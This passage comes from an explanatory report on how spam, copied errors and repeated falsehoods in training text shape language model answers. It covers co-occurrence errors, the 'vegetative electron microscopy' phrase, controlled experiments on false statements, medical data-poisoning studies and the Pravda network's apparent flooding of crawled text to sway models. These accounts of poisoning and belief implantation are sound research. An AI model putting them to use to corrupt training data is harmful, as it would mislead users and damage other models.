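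As a check, the researchers mixed such pages into the Pile at 0.5% and built a new vocabulary. The name became token 181,497, close to its real number in GPT-4o's vocabulary, and three fragments of the name also got numbers close to their real ones. Larger or smaller shares gave a clearly worse match.

The estimate depends on GPT-4o's source text following the same curve as the open corpora. In tests on corpora with known contents, the true frequency usually fell between the outer curves, but for Dolma it did so only 60% to 69% of the time when the curves came from the other three corpora. On mC4, a multilingual relative of C4, the method estimated that 3.13% of the Chinese text was polluted, when the true figure was 2.14%. The estimate also depends on OpenAI having built the vocabulary from the same text it trained the model on. If Land's explanation is right, the estimate applies only to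 the text used to build the vocabulary, and the model may have trained on much less spam.

The check against the Pile also has a weakness. Nearly all of the Pile is English, and the check reproduces the token's number when the added pages make up 0.5% of all the text. The claim is that such pages make up 0.5% of the Chinese text, which would be a much smaller amount. The 0.5% figure is best read as a rough guess that nobody outside OpenAI can verify.

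The paper also states that the performer's name occurs about 2.6 times as often as a polite Chinese word for "hello". The greeting is token 188,633, which is so close to the name's number that the curve gives them almost the same frequency. The factor of 2.6 probably comes from measuring text by length, because the name has five characters and the greeting has two.

### A news page wrapped in gambling phrases

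Spammers also insert these phrases into unrelated pages on other people's websites so that search engines will show them. MIT Technology Review found a Chinese porn site's name on a search results page of a US National Institutes of Health website. The same name appeared in at least five GPT-4o tokens.

In mC4, Zhang and colleagues found a similar page that a crawler had saved in October 2019. Its beginning and end are full of spam, and the name of one lottery game appears 67 times. But most of the page is ordinary Chinese news, so a filter that evaluates whole pages could easily keep it.

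When spammers hijack a page and put lottery names before and after its article, a model trained on the page learns to associate gambling phrases with the article's subject. During pretraining, the model has to predict the article after seeing lottery names, then predict more lottery names after seeing the article. The effect is probably greatest on subjects that few pages cover. If only ten pages mentioned Ostley Bridge and spammers had hijacked four of them, lottery names would appear on 40% of the pages a model could use to learn about the bridge.

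### Words that often occur together

Research on whether such associations lead to wrong answers tests whether a model answers with a word that often appears near the subject when the correct word appears there less often. This general tendency would make the associations harmful, but the research does not use spam pages.

In *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, Kang and Choi (2023) asked GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters trained on the Pile, to complete statements of fact. They then counted the documents in the Pile that mention both the subject and each possible answer. The table shows some of GPT-J's mistakes, with the number of shared documents in brackets.

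| Statement | Correct answer | GPT-J's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Bell Labs is owned by | Nokia (1,744) | Google (5,167) |
| Tim Mitchell was born in | Detroit (19) | London (246) |
| Yutaka Abe died in | Kyoto (14) | Tokyo (43) |

In 38% of GPT-J's errors, its answer appeared with the subject in more documents than the correct answer did. For facts whose correct answer almost never appeared with the subject, the share was 95%. This rise is partly automatic, since nearly any wrong answer will appear with the subject more often than a correct one that hardly ever does. The wrong answers GPT-J gave are better evidence that it favored words that often appear with the subject. For these rarest facts, its wrong answers appeared in an average of 26% of the documents that mention the subject, while the correct answer appeared in about 1%.

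Models also learn to rely on which words occur together because it is a good clue to the truth. When Kang and Choi limited the options to plausible answers for each type of question, a program that always picked the word sharing the most documents with the subject got about 60% right, as many as GPT-J. Larger models answered more questions correctly, but they too did worse on facts whose subject and answer rarely appear together. Further training on rare facts helped GPT-J with those facts but made little difference to others. Zhang, Li and Wu found in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* that when developers teach a model new facts from a small amount of text, it tends to learn which words occur together instead of the fact that connects them.

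Facts with rare answers may be harder for other reasons, so counts from an existing corpus cannot prove that word associations cause the errors. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) controlled the associations. They invented 20,000 people, much as Allen-Zhu and Li had done, and varied how strongly a person's surname determined facts such as birthplace, from no connection up to a 90% probability. They trained models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters on biographies of half of the people, then fine-tuned them to answer questions about people whose biographies they had been trained on and to reply "I don't know" about others.

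As the link between surname and facts grew stronger, the models recalled fewer facts about people in their training data, even though guessing from the surname alone would have become more accurate. They also invented more answers about people who weren't in the data, and tended to give the answers the surname suggested. Both effects appeared at every model size. Stronger links also made the false answers harder to detect, because the usual methods look for signs of uncertainty, and a model shows few of them when it guesses from a strong pattern.

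Commercial models showed similar signs. Researchers asked GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and two smaller models short factual questions and measured how often the names in each question and answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. When the overlap was high, the models were more confident and their false answers were harder to detect. One question asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. The correct answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, but the model's answer was the Association for Computing Machinery, a society for computer scientists. "Computer scientist" overlaps about eight times as much with that association as with the academy.

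Fame alone can have a similar effect. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026) changed only the wrong options in a multiple-choice test. When the wrong options were people, places or things with more Wikipedia page views than the correct answer, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell from 65.1% to 58.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 62.8% to 55.4% and o1-mini's from 70.1% to 64.5%. Several smaller open models' scores barely changed, and one model did better, perhaps because some famous names are easy to rule out. The strong correlation the paper reports between choosing a popular option and being wrong was almost inevitable, because every wrong option in that version of the test was more popular than the correct one.

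## "Vegetative electron microscopy": an error that models learned

Two words can also end up side by side in training text by accident. No laboratory technique is called "vegetative electron microscopy." The real technique is scanning electron microscopy (SEM), which builds an image by sweeping a beam of electrons across a surface. Biologists call cells "vegetative" when they are growing normally and not forming spores. The nonsense phrase has appeared in about two dozen scientific papers, and several language models have learned it.

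### A merged scan and a misplaced dot

The oldest trace of the phrase is in a 1959 article in *Bacteriological Reviews*, which printed its pages in two columns. The left column has a sentence about "what happens to the vegetative cell wall", and directly across from it is a sentence about examining something "by means of electron microscopy". Text-recognition software that reads straight across the page joins "vegetative" to "electron microscopy".

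Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025) report in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* that scanning merged the columns of two 1950s papers from this journal in this way. The three work at Queensland University of Technology and wrote the article for The Conversation, where academics write for the public.

Decades later, probably for an unrelated reason, the phrase appeared in the English captions and abstracts of two Iranian papers, from 2017 and 2019. Snoswell and colleagues, who found it there, attribute it to a translation error. The Farsi words for "scanning" (*robeshi*) and "vegetative" (*royashi*) differ by one dot in writing, because the letter for *b* has one dot beneath it and the letter for *y* has two. The mistake could have happened when someone typed the Farsi or when a person or a program translated it.

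### How the phrase came to light

Retraction Watch (2025), a news site about withdrawn research, reports in *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* that a Russian chemist noticed the phrase in November 2022 in a paper about removing ibuprofen from wastewater. The chemist commented on PubPeer, a forum where scientists discuss published work. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer in Kazakhstan who looks for scientific fraud, then found the phrase in several other papers, most of which had authors from Iran.

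Investigators call such a phrase a fingerprint because it suggests that a paper mill, a business that sells fabricated papers, may have been involved. According to Nicholas Wise of the University of Cambridge, the wastewater paper matched a Farsi advertisement on the messaging service Telegram that offered authorship. Magazinov suggested that an AI model had picked up the phrase from the 1959 scan and written it into a text, which members of one network then plagiarized in their own papers.

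By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers with the phrase, according to Snoswell and colleagues. The count may include the 1959 article, which Google also returns for the phrase. Either way, the number is tiny compared with the 130 million articles that the Problematic Paper Screener checks each week. The program now looks for this phrase along with many other fingerprints.

Publishers responded to the error in different ways. Springer Nature retracted the wastewater paper in 2024, after an investigation of a group of articles found problems including compromised peer review, irrelevant references and nonstandard phrases. MDPI corrected a different paper, changing "vegetative" to "scanning" and removing some irrelevant citations.

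Elsevier at first defended the phrase in a 2024 paper in its journal *Industrial Crops and Products*. A spokesperson told Retraction Watch that the editor-in-chief accepted it as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures". But the sentence was about cellulose that bacteria had made from date syrup, and this cellulose is not a vegetative structure. Commenters on *Vegetative Electron Microscopy*, a post on the language blog Languagehat, found that the paper was summarizing an older study, which had used the correct term. Elsevier later issued a correction.

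### Testing the models

Snoswell and colleagues gave language models snippets of the two 1950s papers and checked whether the models continued them with the nonsense phrase or with something sensible. The table adds each model's release year.

| Model | Released | Completed the text with the nonsense phrase |
|---|---|---|
| BERT (Google) | 2018 | No |
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | 2019 | No |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 2020 | Yes, consistently |
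| GPT-3.5, instruct version (OpenAI) | 2023 | Yes |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 2024 | Yes |
| Claude 3.5 (Anthropic) | 2024 | Yes |

In the article's screenshot of the GPT-3.5 result, the 17 most likely continuations were all "vegetative electron microscopy". According to the caption, they were 2.2 times more likely than the next prediction. If the phrase and that next prediction had been the only two possibilities, the model would have chosen the phrase about 69% of the time. The article does not include the snippets or the number of times the researchers ran each one.

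The team concluded from this pattern that the phrase had entered the training data by the time OpenAI trained GPT-3. Witzenberger said in Freethink's *AI thinks "vegetative electron microscopy" is real* that the older models do not produce it, "so we know kind of when this must have happened."

The test shows which of these models first learned the phrase, but not when the phrase reached the web. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2, and Wei and colleagues found that larger models need fewer copies of a text to memorize it. GPT-2 might therefore have had the merged scan in its training data and failed to memorize it. The comparison with BERT is even less exact, because BERT was designed to fill in missing words rather than continue a text.

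More generally, a model's ability to complete a text doesn't prove that it was trained on that text. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) describes fine-tuning a model on examples that look like gibberish, after which it continued a passage about tokenizers largely word for word. The result is a weak objection here because the examples were built to produce it. It is hard to see why a model would follow "vegetative" with "electron microscopy" in a passage about cell walls unless it had learned the phrase somewhere.

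### Was Common Crawl the source?

Snoswell and colleagues call Common Crawl only the "most likely" route for the error into the models' training data, an inference they made by comparing what developers had disclosed about each model's sources. OpenAI listed Common Crawl as a source for GPT-3, while GPT-2 learned from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and BERT from Wikipedia and a collection of books.

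GPT-3's new sources also included two collections of books whose contents OpenAI has not described, and either could contain scanned text. Common Crawl consists mostly of web pages, while publishers usually post scanned journals as PDF files, so the merged text probably had to appear on an ordinary web page before Common Crawl could include it. Nobody has identified such a page. The 2017 and 2019 papers are another possible source, because GPT-3's web data runs to 2019.

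Searching the old snapshots for the phrase would be more direct, but Snoswell and colleagues point out that the archive is millions of gigabytes, too large for most researchers outside large technology companies to search. A smaller search is possible in C4, which comes from the April 2019 snapshot. Finding the phrase there would show that Common Crawl had it in time for GPT-3, but its absence would prove little because C4's filters dropped so many pages.

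### Translators or models

Freethink wrote that the Australian team had "seemingly proven" Magazinov's theory. The test supports the part about models learning the phrase, but it does not show that any author got the phrase from a model. Much of the evidence about the papers suggests that the phrase came from translation instead.

The 2017 and 2019 papers came out before GPT-3 existed. The Russian chemist's comment and Magazinov's first search date from 2022, and ChatGPT was not released until 30 November of that year, so the early papers cannot have come from ChatGPT. Paid writing tools built on GPT-3 were already on sale by then, so a model could have been involved in the later ones.

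The authors' nationality is harder to explain with models, because a chatbot would offer the phrase to users in any country, whereas the misplaced dot affects only people working from Farsi. A commenter on Languagehat also noticed that many of the papers print "SEM" beside the phrase, as in "vegetative electron microscope (SEM)". The authors evidently meant scanning electron microscopy, and a translation program could easily have turned one misspelled word into "vegetative" and left the abbreviation unchanged.

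Authors may also have copied the phrase from one another. *Widespread misidentification of scanning electron microscope instruments* (2025) compared the microscope named in the text of 11,314 materials science articles with the label visible in their published images. The two did not match in 21.2% of the articles. The study did not look at the nonsense phrase, but it suggests that many descriptions of electron microscopy are careless or come from elsewhere.

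Mistranslation is therefore the better explanation for the papers up to 2022, and probably for many of the later ones. Snoswell and colleagues link the increase in the 2020s to AI models, but paper mills and translation software were spreading in the same years. The two causes could also have worked together. One Languagehat commenter imagined an overworked translator who doubts the phrase, searches for it, finds the 1959 scan and decides it must be real. A model's output could have the same effect on an author.

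To separate the causes, a researcher could ask models to write or translate many descriptions of electron microscopy, with and without the misspelled Farsi word, and count how often "vegetative electron microscopy" appears. This task is very different from completing a 1959 article about bacteria.

### Why the phrase is easy to learn

A model's predictions tend to follow the frequencies in its training text, so how likely it is to produce a phrase depends on which other words could have come next. Suppose a corpus contains "scanning electron microscopy" 2 million times and "vegetative electron microscopy" 20 times.

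| Text so far | Possible next words | Chance of the nonsense phrase |
|---|---|---|
| "We examined the samples by" | "scanning" (2 million times), "vegetative" (20 times) | About 1 in 100,000 |
| "We examined the samples by vegetative electron" | "microscopy" (20 times) | Nearly certain |

In the first row, the correct term outnumbers the wrong one, so a model that describes an experiment from scratch should almost never write the phrase. In the second row, no other text corrects the model, because scientists have no reason to write "vegetative electron" followed by a different word. This fits Eichin and colleagues' finding that the rest of the training text did almost nothing to counteract passages with five or fewer copies. Most false claims do compete with a true one, and the experiments on repeated false statements deal with those.

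It also explains how GPT-3 could learn the phrase so well even though few papers contain it. Prompts taken from the 1950s articles lead a model toward the second row, or close to it, while ordinary requests for help with a materials science paper lead to the first.

Models learned this error from their training text, unlike many of the falsehoods that chatbots invent. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that the way developers train models would produce errors even if the training text contained none.

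### Why it is hard to remove

Deduplication does not remove a phrase like this, because the papers that contain it are different documents and a three-word match is far below the 50 tokens that Lee and colleagues required. Quality filters would probably keep these papers too, because they look like ordinary scientific writing. Retracting a paper changes the publisher's page but not the copies already stored in old snapshots.

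A developer who knows about the phrase can delete every page that contains it. Snoswell and colleagues object that this would also delete legitimate pages, such as their own article, that could teach a model that the phrase is nonsense. The developer could instead keep the pages that discuss the error and remove the rest, which would be manageable for a few dozen papers. A phrase that nobody has noticed is much harder to deal with. Freethink points out that the Australian team's method doesn't solve this problem, because a researcher has to suspect a phrase before testing for it.

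Snoswell and colleagues call the phrase a "digital fossil", an error that AI systems preserve and reinforce until it is nearly impossible to remove from human knowledge. François Chollet, an AI researcher outside the team, told Freethink that the problem will grow as training data includes more text written by models. The phrase could then spread through the same kind of loop as the translation errors in small Wikipedias.

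So far there is good evidence only for preservation. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 still completed the old articles with the phrase, but their training data was newer and probably included some of the papers from the 2020s. Each model may have learned the error from human-made pages rather than from the output of earlier models.

Freethink's other example, Google's AI advising people to put glue on pizza, is probably not a fossil. 404 Media traced the advice to a joke on Reddit, and Google's search summaries rely on retrieved web pages, so Google could stop the advice by excluding that page.

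### Models released in 2026

The published tests end with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, so they do not show whether the models of 2026 still produce the phrase. Newer models are larger or better trained and may be more likely to recite the 1959 scan. But they have probably also learned from the many articles published since February 2025 that explain why the phrase is nonsense, which the earlier models did not have.

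Even with search off, a model could explain the error when asked what vegetative electron microscopy is and still use the phrase when completing the old article, because the question and the article are different contexts. Asking is therefore not enough to show whether a model reproduces the error. A proper comparison would repeat the 2025 prompts with search off, then add requests to write and translate descriptions of real experiments.

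## Repeated false statements: experiments on when a model's answer changes

Unlike "vegetative electron microscopy", most false claims compete with a true version in the training text. Dana Pell's mistaken report of 14 cracked cables on Ostley Bridge, for example, competes with the engineers' figure of 4. Researchers train models on text in which they control how often each version occurs, to find out how much false text it takes to change a model's answer and whether models simply give the more common version.

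### Measuring belief

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, measure the strength of a model's belief as the difference between two logarithms:

belief gap = log P(correct answer) − log P(false answer)

Suppose a model gives "4" a probability of 0.3 and "14" a probability of 0.1 when someone asks how many of the bridge's cables have cracks. The gap is log 0.3 − log 0.1 = log 3, or about 1.1. If training on reposts of Pell's article then changes the probabilities to 0.1 and 0.4, the gap becomes log ¼, or about −1.4. A gap of zero means that the two answers are equally likely, and a negative gap means that 14 is more likely.

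Repeated false statements can make a false answer almost as likely as the true one without changing which answer a model favors. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained models on false capital cities, such as Berlin for France. After 500 false statements about each country, a Qwen2.5 model with 500 million parameters still favored the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. But in those 15 cases, the average gap in log probability between the true and false capitals had shrunk from 18.4 to 0.15 per token. This is equivalent to the odds falling from about 100 million to one to about 1.2 to one.

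To calculate the gap, Churina and colleagues add up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, which puts longer answers at a disadvantage, while Tian and Rizoiu average them. With either method, a change in the gap for one question is more informative than comparing gaps between questions.

### Raising the share of false text

Churina and colleagues used four of Alibaba's pretrained Qwen2.5 models, with 500 million to 7 billion parameters. They chose 52 well-established facts and a plausible false version of each. For example, hockey players hit a puck, and in the false version they hit a ball. The researchers wrote both versions in several styles, including news, encyclopedia articles and forum posts, and continued training the models on a mixture of them. Training used four passages per step for 12,000 steps, so each fact could occur about 900 times.

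| Share of passages with the false version | Share of answers that were false |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | More than 55%, up to about 64% |

(The paper's abstract gives "over 55%" for every share from 50% upward, but the detailed results do not support that.) Another 25% to 35% of answers usually matched neither version. If that figure was 30% throughout, false answers made up about 10%, 43% and at least 79% of the remaining answers. The models therefore followed the proportions in their new training text fairly closely, even though they had already been trained on a huge amount of ordinary text.

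The training text contained only the 52 items. In a web corpus, a false claim about hockey is a tiny part of the text, and the model also keeps training on correct statements about hockey and other subjects. The percentages in the table are therefore a poor guide to pretraining. They are more relevant to a developer who updates a finished model with a narrow batch of new text.

A model's preference tended to stay level for a long stretch of training and then flip within a few saved versions. When all the passages were false, the shift became visible after about 1,000 steps. Answers about concrete, widely known facts changed more than answers about specialized ones. The researchers also asked the questions in Russian, although the training text was in English. Correct answers became rarer in both languages, but the models increasingly gave the false answer in English and more ambiguous answers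 in Russian.

### Scattered errors and one shared error

The Qwen models had already learned the facts, so the experiment cannot show what happens when a model is trained on the true and false versions together from the start. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one.

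In one version of the text, the errors were random. The correct answer to 3(2x + 5) − 4x is 2x + 15, and a random error might turn it into 2x + 11. In the other version, a single false rule produced every error for a given type of problem. The rule might be that a(b + c) equals ab + c, which gives 2x + 5 here.

Krestnikov scored each model by how much probability it gave the correct solution, compared with all the wrong solutions that the error-making program could have produced:

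correct share = P(correct) ÷ (P(correct) + sum of P(each wrong solution))

A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would score 50%. Many earlier studies compared the correct solution with one wrong solution, which makes models look better. Suppose a model gives the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and ten wrong ones 0.05 each. The correct solution is ten times as probable as any one wrong solution, but the wrong solutions together get half the probability. In the main test, Krestnikov's largest model gave the correct solution a higher probability than the single wrong one for 87.4% of problems, but its correct share was 59.0%.

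| Parameters | Correct share, random errors | Correct share, one false rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% |

The smaller models spread probability over wrong solutions that never occurred in training, so their low scores on random errors do not mean that they favored errors. Even on a similar set of problems with no false solutions, the 3.5-million-parameter model had a correct share of only 64.1%, compared with 99.7% for the largest model.

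With one false rule, the correct solution had no advantage at any size. The scores were slightly below 50% partly because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter text tends to get more probability. On problems where both solutions had the same length, scores ranged from 46.7% to 49.3%.

The contrast held in larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. Their correct share was 54.5% to 56.8% when the errors were random and 49.3% to 50.7% when the errors followed one false rule. Krestnikov also altered Wikipedia paragraphs with consistent substitutions, such as changing every "France" to "Japan", and again found that the models did not prefer the originals.

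A consistent error does not always cancel the advantage of the truth. A false rule that changed only the first multiplication in a calculation left the correct solution with 55.6% in the 86-million-parameter model. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this exception.

### When errors outnumber truths

In another set of runs, Krestnikov gave each problem one, two or four random errors for every correct solution. The results are for the 86-million-parameter model.

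| Wrong solutions per correct one | Correct share if the model matched frequencies | Actual correct share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 56.3% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 36.1% |

The first row is below 59.0% because this test used a broader set of problems. With four wrong solutions, the correct one had 36.1% of the probability and the wrong ones averaged at most 16% each, so the correct solution was still much more probable than a typical wrong one.

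When all the errors came from one false rule, the model usually favored the more common solution. Krestnikov tested this only with the smallest model, by comparing pairs of solutions. The model favored the false solution in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% when 80% did. These figures do not mean that the model exaggerated the majority, because a model that matched the frequencies exactly would favor the more common solution in every pair.

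### An explanation that Krestnikov withdrew

The first version of the paper explained the results by compression. Training rewards a model for finding compact patterns, and correct mathematics follows a few compact rules. Random errors follow no rule, so the model has to memorize each one. A single false rule is about as compact as the true one, so training would not favor either.

If this were right, making the false answers harder to describe should have made the model prefer the correct answers more often. Krestnikov used several false rules at once, choosing one at random for each problem. When the correct solution was compared with a single wrong one, accuracy rose from 47% with one false rule to 79% with two, and the first version of the paper treated this as its main evidence. But the share of probability the model gave to correct solutions barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. The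 model had split the same amount of probability between two wrong solutions, so each one was easier to beat.

A second test used a single false rule with an increasingly long table of numbers to memorize. As the table grew, the correct share rose from 55.6% to 71.8% when measured against the one wrong solution in the training text, but fell from 55.6% to 51.3% when measured against all the wrong solutions the rule could have produced. Krestnikov withdrew the claim that models favor the truth more as errors become harder to compress, and now treats compression only as the idea that motivated the experiments.

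It did matter whether a model could predict the error from the problem. In one set of runs, a digit visible in the problem determined which wrong answer appeared. The share of correct answers then fell to between 43% and 45% in the larger models, about 12 points lower than with random errors. The correct solution still usually had a higher probability than the specific wrong one in the training text. Krestnikov could not establish whether the models had moved toward the false answers or had just become less sure of the correct ones.

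### Why reprints behave like a shared error

Suppose 20 reporters count the cracked cables on Ostley Bridge. Eight get 4, and the other 12 each get a different wrong number. A model that matches these frequencies gives "4" a probability of 0.4 and each wrong number 0.05, so it answers 4. Now suppose that eight pages give 4 and the other 12 are reprints of Pell's article, which gives 14. The model gives "4" a probability of 0.4 and "14" a probability of 0.6, so it answers 14, even though the number of false pages is the same.

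The 12 separate mistakes resemble Krestnikov's random errors, because the question doesn't help predict which wrong number will come next. Reprints resemble the single false rule. After enough copies, "14" is as predictable as "4", and the correct figure no longer benefits from the wrong answers being split among different numbers. It also loses any small extra advantage that training gives it.

This is an inference, since Krestnikov's false rules applied to thousands of different problems and no run repeated a single false statement many times. But Churina and colleagues found support for it when they gave each fact only one false alternative. The models' answers roughly matched the proportions of the two.

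### Small amounts of false text

False claims rarely make up half of a training corpus, so several experiments have mixed a small amount of false text into a much larger amount of other text. Tian and Rizoiu used real misinformation about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Police in New South Wales had announced legal action against 183 people, 24 of them charged with deliberately lighting fires. People then posted on Facebook that police had arrested more than 180 arsonists.

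The researchers continued training a Qwen3.5 model on 256,000 tokens that included 100 passages from such posts, which made up 1.76% of the tokens. In two comparison conditions, they replaced those passages with corrected versions or with unrelated neutral text. They trained three models in each condition and gave each model 12 requests, such as to summarize the fires or write a public briefing.

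| Text in place of the posts | Answers that claimed arrests for arson |
|---|---|
| The false posts | 15 of 36 |
| Corrected posts | 3 of 36 |
| Neutral text | 1 of 36 |

The number of answers containing the claim varied a lot between the three models trained on the false posts, at 5, 2 and 8 out of 12 each. Of these 15 false answers, 13 were responses to the 10 of the 12 requests that did not mention arson.

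Only 7 of the 15 answers included the number 183. Others gave 133, 18 or 13, so a search for 183 would have missed more than half of the false claims. To test the effects of the number and the story separately, the researchers wrote new passages that used either 24 or 183, and either the phrase "arrests for arson" or an accurate description of the charges. With the arson phrase, 7 of 12 answers claimed arrests when the number was 24, and 8 of 12 did when it was 183. With the accurate description, no answers claimed arrests, but 5 of 12 repeated 183 when the passages had used it. The models thus learned the wording and the number separately. A false story could survive in a model even if the pages that spread it disagreed about the figures.

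Though small for an experiment, a share of 1.76% would come to about 264 billion tokens in FineWeb, which has 15 trillion. The number of documents may be a more useful guide than the share. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) measured that number for a much larger model in *Believe It or Not*, which tested whether developers could deliberately change a model's beliefs for safety purposes. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, on generated documents that supported a false claim, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F. They mixed these with an equal number of ordinary pages from C4.

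The false belief usually took hold after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or about 1 million to 5 million tokens. Claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity, needed more. When the length of training was fixed, repeating a smaller set of documents many times worked about as well as using 40,000 different ones for the more plausible claims. For one very implausible claim, using only 2,000 different documents cut the rate of false answers from 80% to 50%. Repetition can therefore replace variety when a claim is believable, as reprinted news errors usually are.

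These counts probably understate the number needed in pretraining, because half of the text Slocum and colleagues used supported the false claim, and the model saw that text at the very end of its training. Wei and colleagues found that models memorized less from the same number of copies when the corpus was larger, and that copies had more effect late in training.

A study by the neurosurgeon Eric Oermann and his team, published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, comes closer to the conditions of pretraining. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary by the US government health agency AHRQ, reports that the team put false medical information into a popular training dataset and that even a small amount led to models that could endanger patients. In an article by NYU Langone, the hospital system where he works, Oermann attributed the risk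 to models' heavy reliance on unverified training data.

Standard tests may not reveal the damage from false training data. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* describes what appears to be the same data-poisoning study, in which the corrupted models could still do well on common benchmarks. Similarly, Tian and Rizoiu found that a model trained on false capital cities scored only 0.3 points lower on MMLU than one trained on the true ones, a difference that could easily be chance.

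### Source quality and wording against frequency

If a model gave more weight to careful writing or trustworthy publishers, it could favor a true claim over a false one with more copies. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested this with invented biographies of 1,000 people. For each person, they wrote five texts in one style with one set of facts and five in another style with conflicting facts. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on all the texts and checked which facts it gave the higher probability. A score of 50% would mean the style made no difference.

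| Comparison | Share of facts where the first style won |
|---|---|
| Newspaper or novel | 63.9% |
| Newspaper or social media | 60.7% |
| Correct or poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Newspaper or scientific report | 50.3% |

The model favored facts from newspapers over facts from novels, even when the test sentences were written like a novel. In a separate test on the Pythia models, larger models preferred newspaper style more strongly.

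Li and colleagues suspected that this preference came from frequency. Newspapers usually agree with other text and novels often do not, so a model could learn to treat newspaper style as a sign of agreement. To test this, they added more biographies in neutral styles. When the added biographies supported the newspaper and novel versions equally, the preference disappeared. When nine out of ten supported the novel versions, the model favored the novels even for people the added biographies did not mention. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that a label marking reliable text can have a similar effect.

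A preference for formal writing would do little against copied news errors. Pell's article is written in newspaper style, and every site that reprints it copies the style along with the wrong number.

Slocum and colleagues found that the false belief took hold equally well whether they rewrote their documents to cite well-known people and institutions, invented ones or none at all. Replacing technical terms with everyday language weakened the belief on some tests. The belief depended more on whether the documents agreed with one another and stated the claim directly. These results may differ from those of Li and colleagues because Slocum and colleagues' training text contained few competing statements for a respected name to outweigh.

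Models also react to repetition in text supplied with a question, such as web search results. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 models two conflicting tables about an invented person or thing and named a source for each. Most models favored governments and newspapers over individuals and social media accounts. But when the prompt included the same social media account's table twice, all 13 switched to that account's version. Listing two accounts above a single table mostly left the preference for the government in place, so repetition mattered more than the number of sources.

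### Correct answers and wrong decisions

Tian and Rizoiu also tested how a changed belief affects a task that depends on it. In their game, a program shows eight cities, and the model answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is among four of them. The program then applies a fixed rule to those answers to pick a city.

After training on 1,000 false statements about each country, eight models favored the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of direct comparisons. In the game, however, the program picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did with models trained on true statements. The models' yes-or-no answers also became less accurate, so the program more often picked cities that were neither the true nor the false capital. With Google's Gemma 2, the program's accuracy fell from 88.1% to 61.7%.

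The researchers then tried to repair one of the models. After further training on text that left out the affected countries, the number of prompts that drew a false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Training on the correct capitals restored the direct answers, and the models favored the true capital in at least 96.4% of comparisons. Yet the program picked the right city only 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than choosing at random among eight. With models that had never trained on the false statements but went through the same correction, it was right 88.4% of the time.

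That failure occurred when false statements had replaced the true ones in training. On the web, false claims usually appear alongside true ones, and the researchers tested that mix too. The program's accuracy was then 88.8% before the correction and 82.7% after it, so the model kept most of its ability to use the facts.

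## The Pravda network: mass reposting and AI training data

The Pravda network is a group of websites that repost and machine-translate pro-Kremlin articles, about 3.6 million of them in 2024. Several research groups think its operators publish mainly for AI systems, not for human readers. If they are right, the operators are using the open web to try to change what models believe, which Slocum and colleagues did with generated documents. There is little evidence so far that the network's text has affected any model's training, but much more evidence that chatbots find its pages, and those of Russian state media, when they search the web.

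### How the network works

The Pravda network went online in April 2022, two months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It is separate from Pravda.ru, an older Russian news site. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, identified the network in February 2024 and found that TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea, administers it. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, counted about 150 domains aimed at 49 countries (*A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools*, 2025). Some domains, such as News-Kiev.ru, target a region, and others, such as Trump.News-Pravda.com, target a subject.

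The sites republish text from Russian state media, government offices and pro-Kremlin influencers, often in translation, and publish no original articles. A single claim can therefore appear in dozens of languages on sites that look independent. Deduplication that compares wording misses these translations.

The figure of 3.6 million articles a year comes from the American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025). The US nonprofit estimated that the network published 20,273 articles every 48 hours and extended that rate to a year. Its sample left out some of the most active sites, so the true number could be higher. Pulse Z cites a lower figure of about 6,000 articles a day in 2024, or 2.2 million a year, from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank. By May 2025 the rate had reached as many as 23,000 a day. All these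 figures count reposts and translations, so the number of different stories is much smaller.

### Whether AI is the target

The American Sunlight Project coined the term "LLM grooming" for flooding the web with text so that large language models will repeat its claims. The main evidence that the Pravda network does this deliberately is its small audience. Pravda-en.com, one of its English sites, averaged 955 visitors a month, compared with 14.4 million for the Russian state broadcaster RT. The network's Telegram channels averaged 43 followers. Publishing thousands of articles a day makes little sense for so few readers, but it could make sense if the articles are meant for crawlers that collect AI training data.

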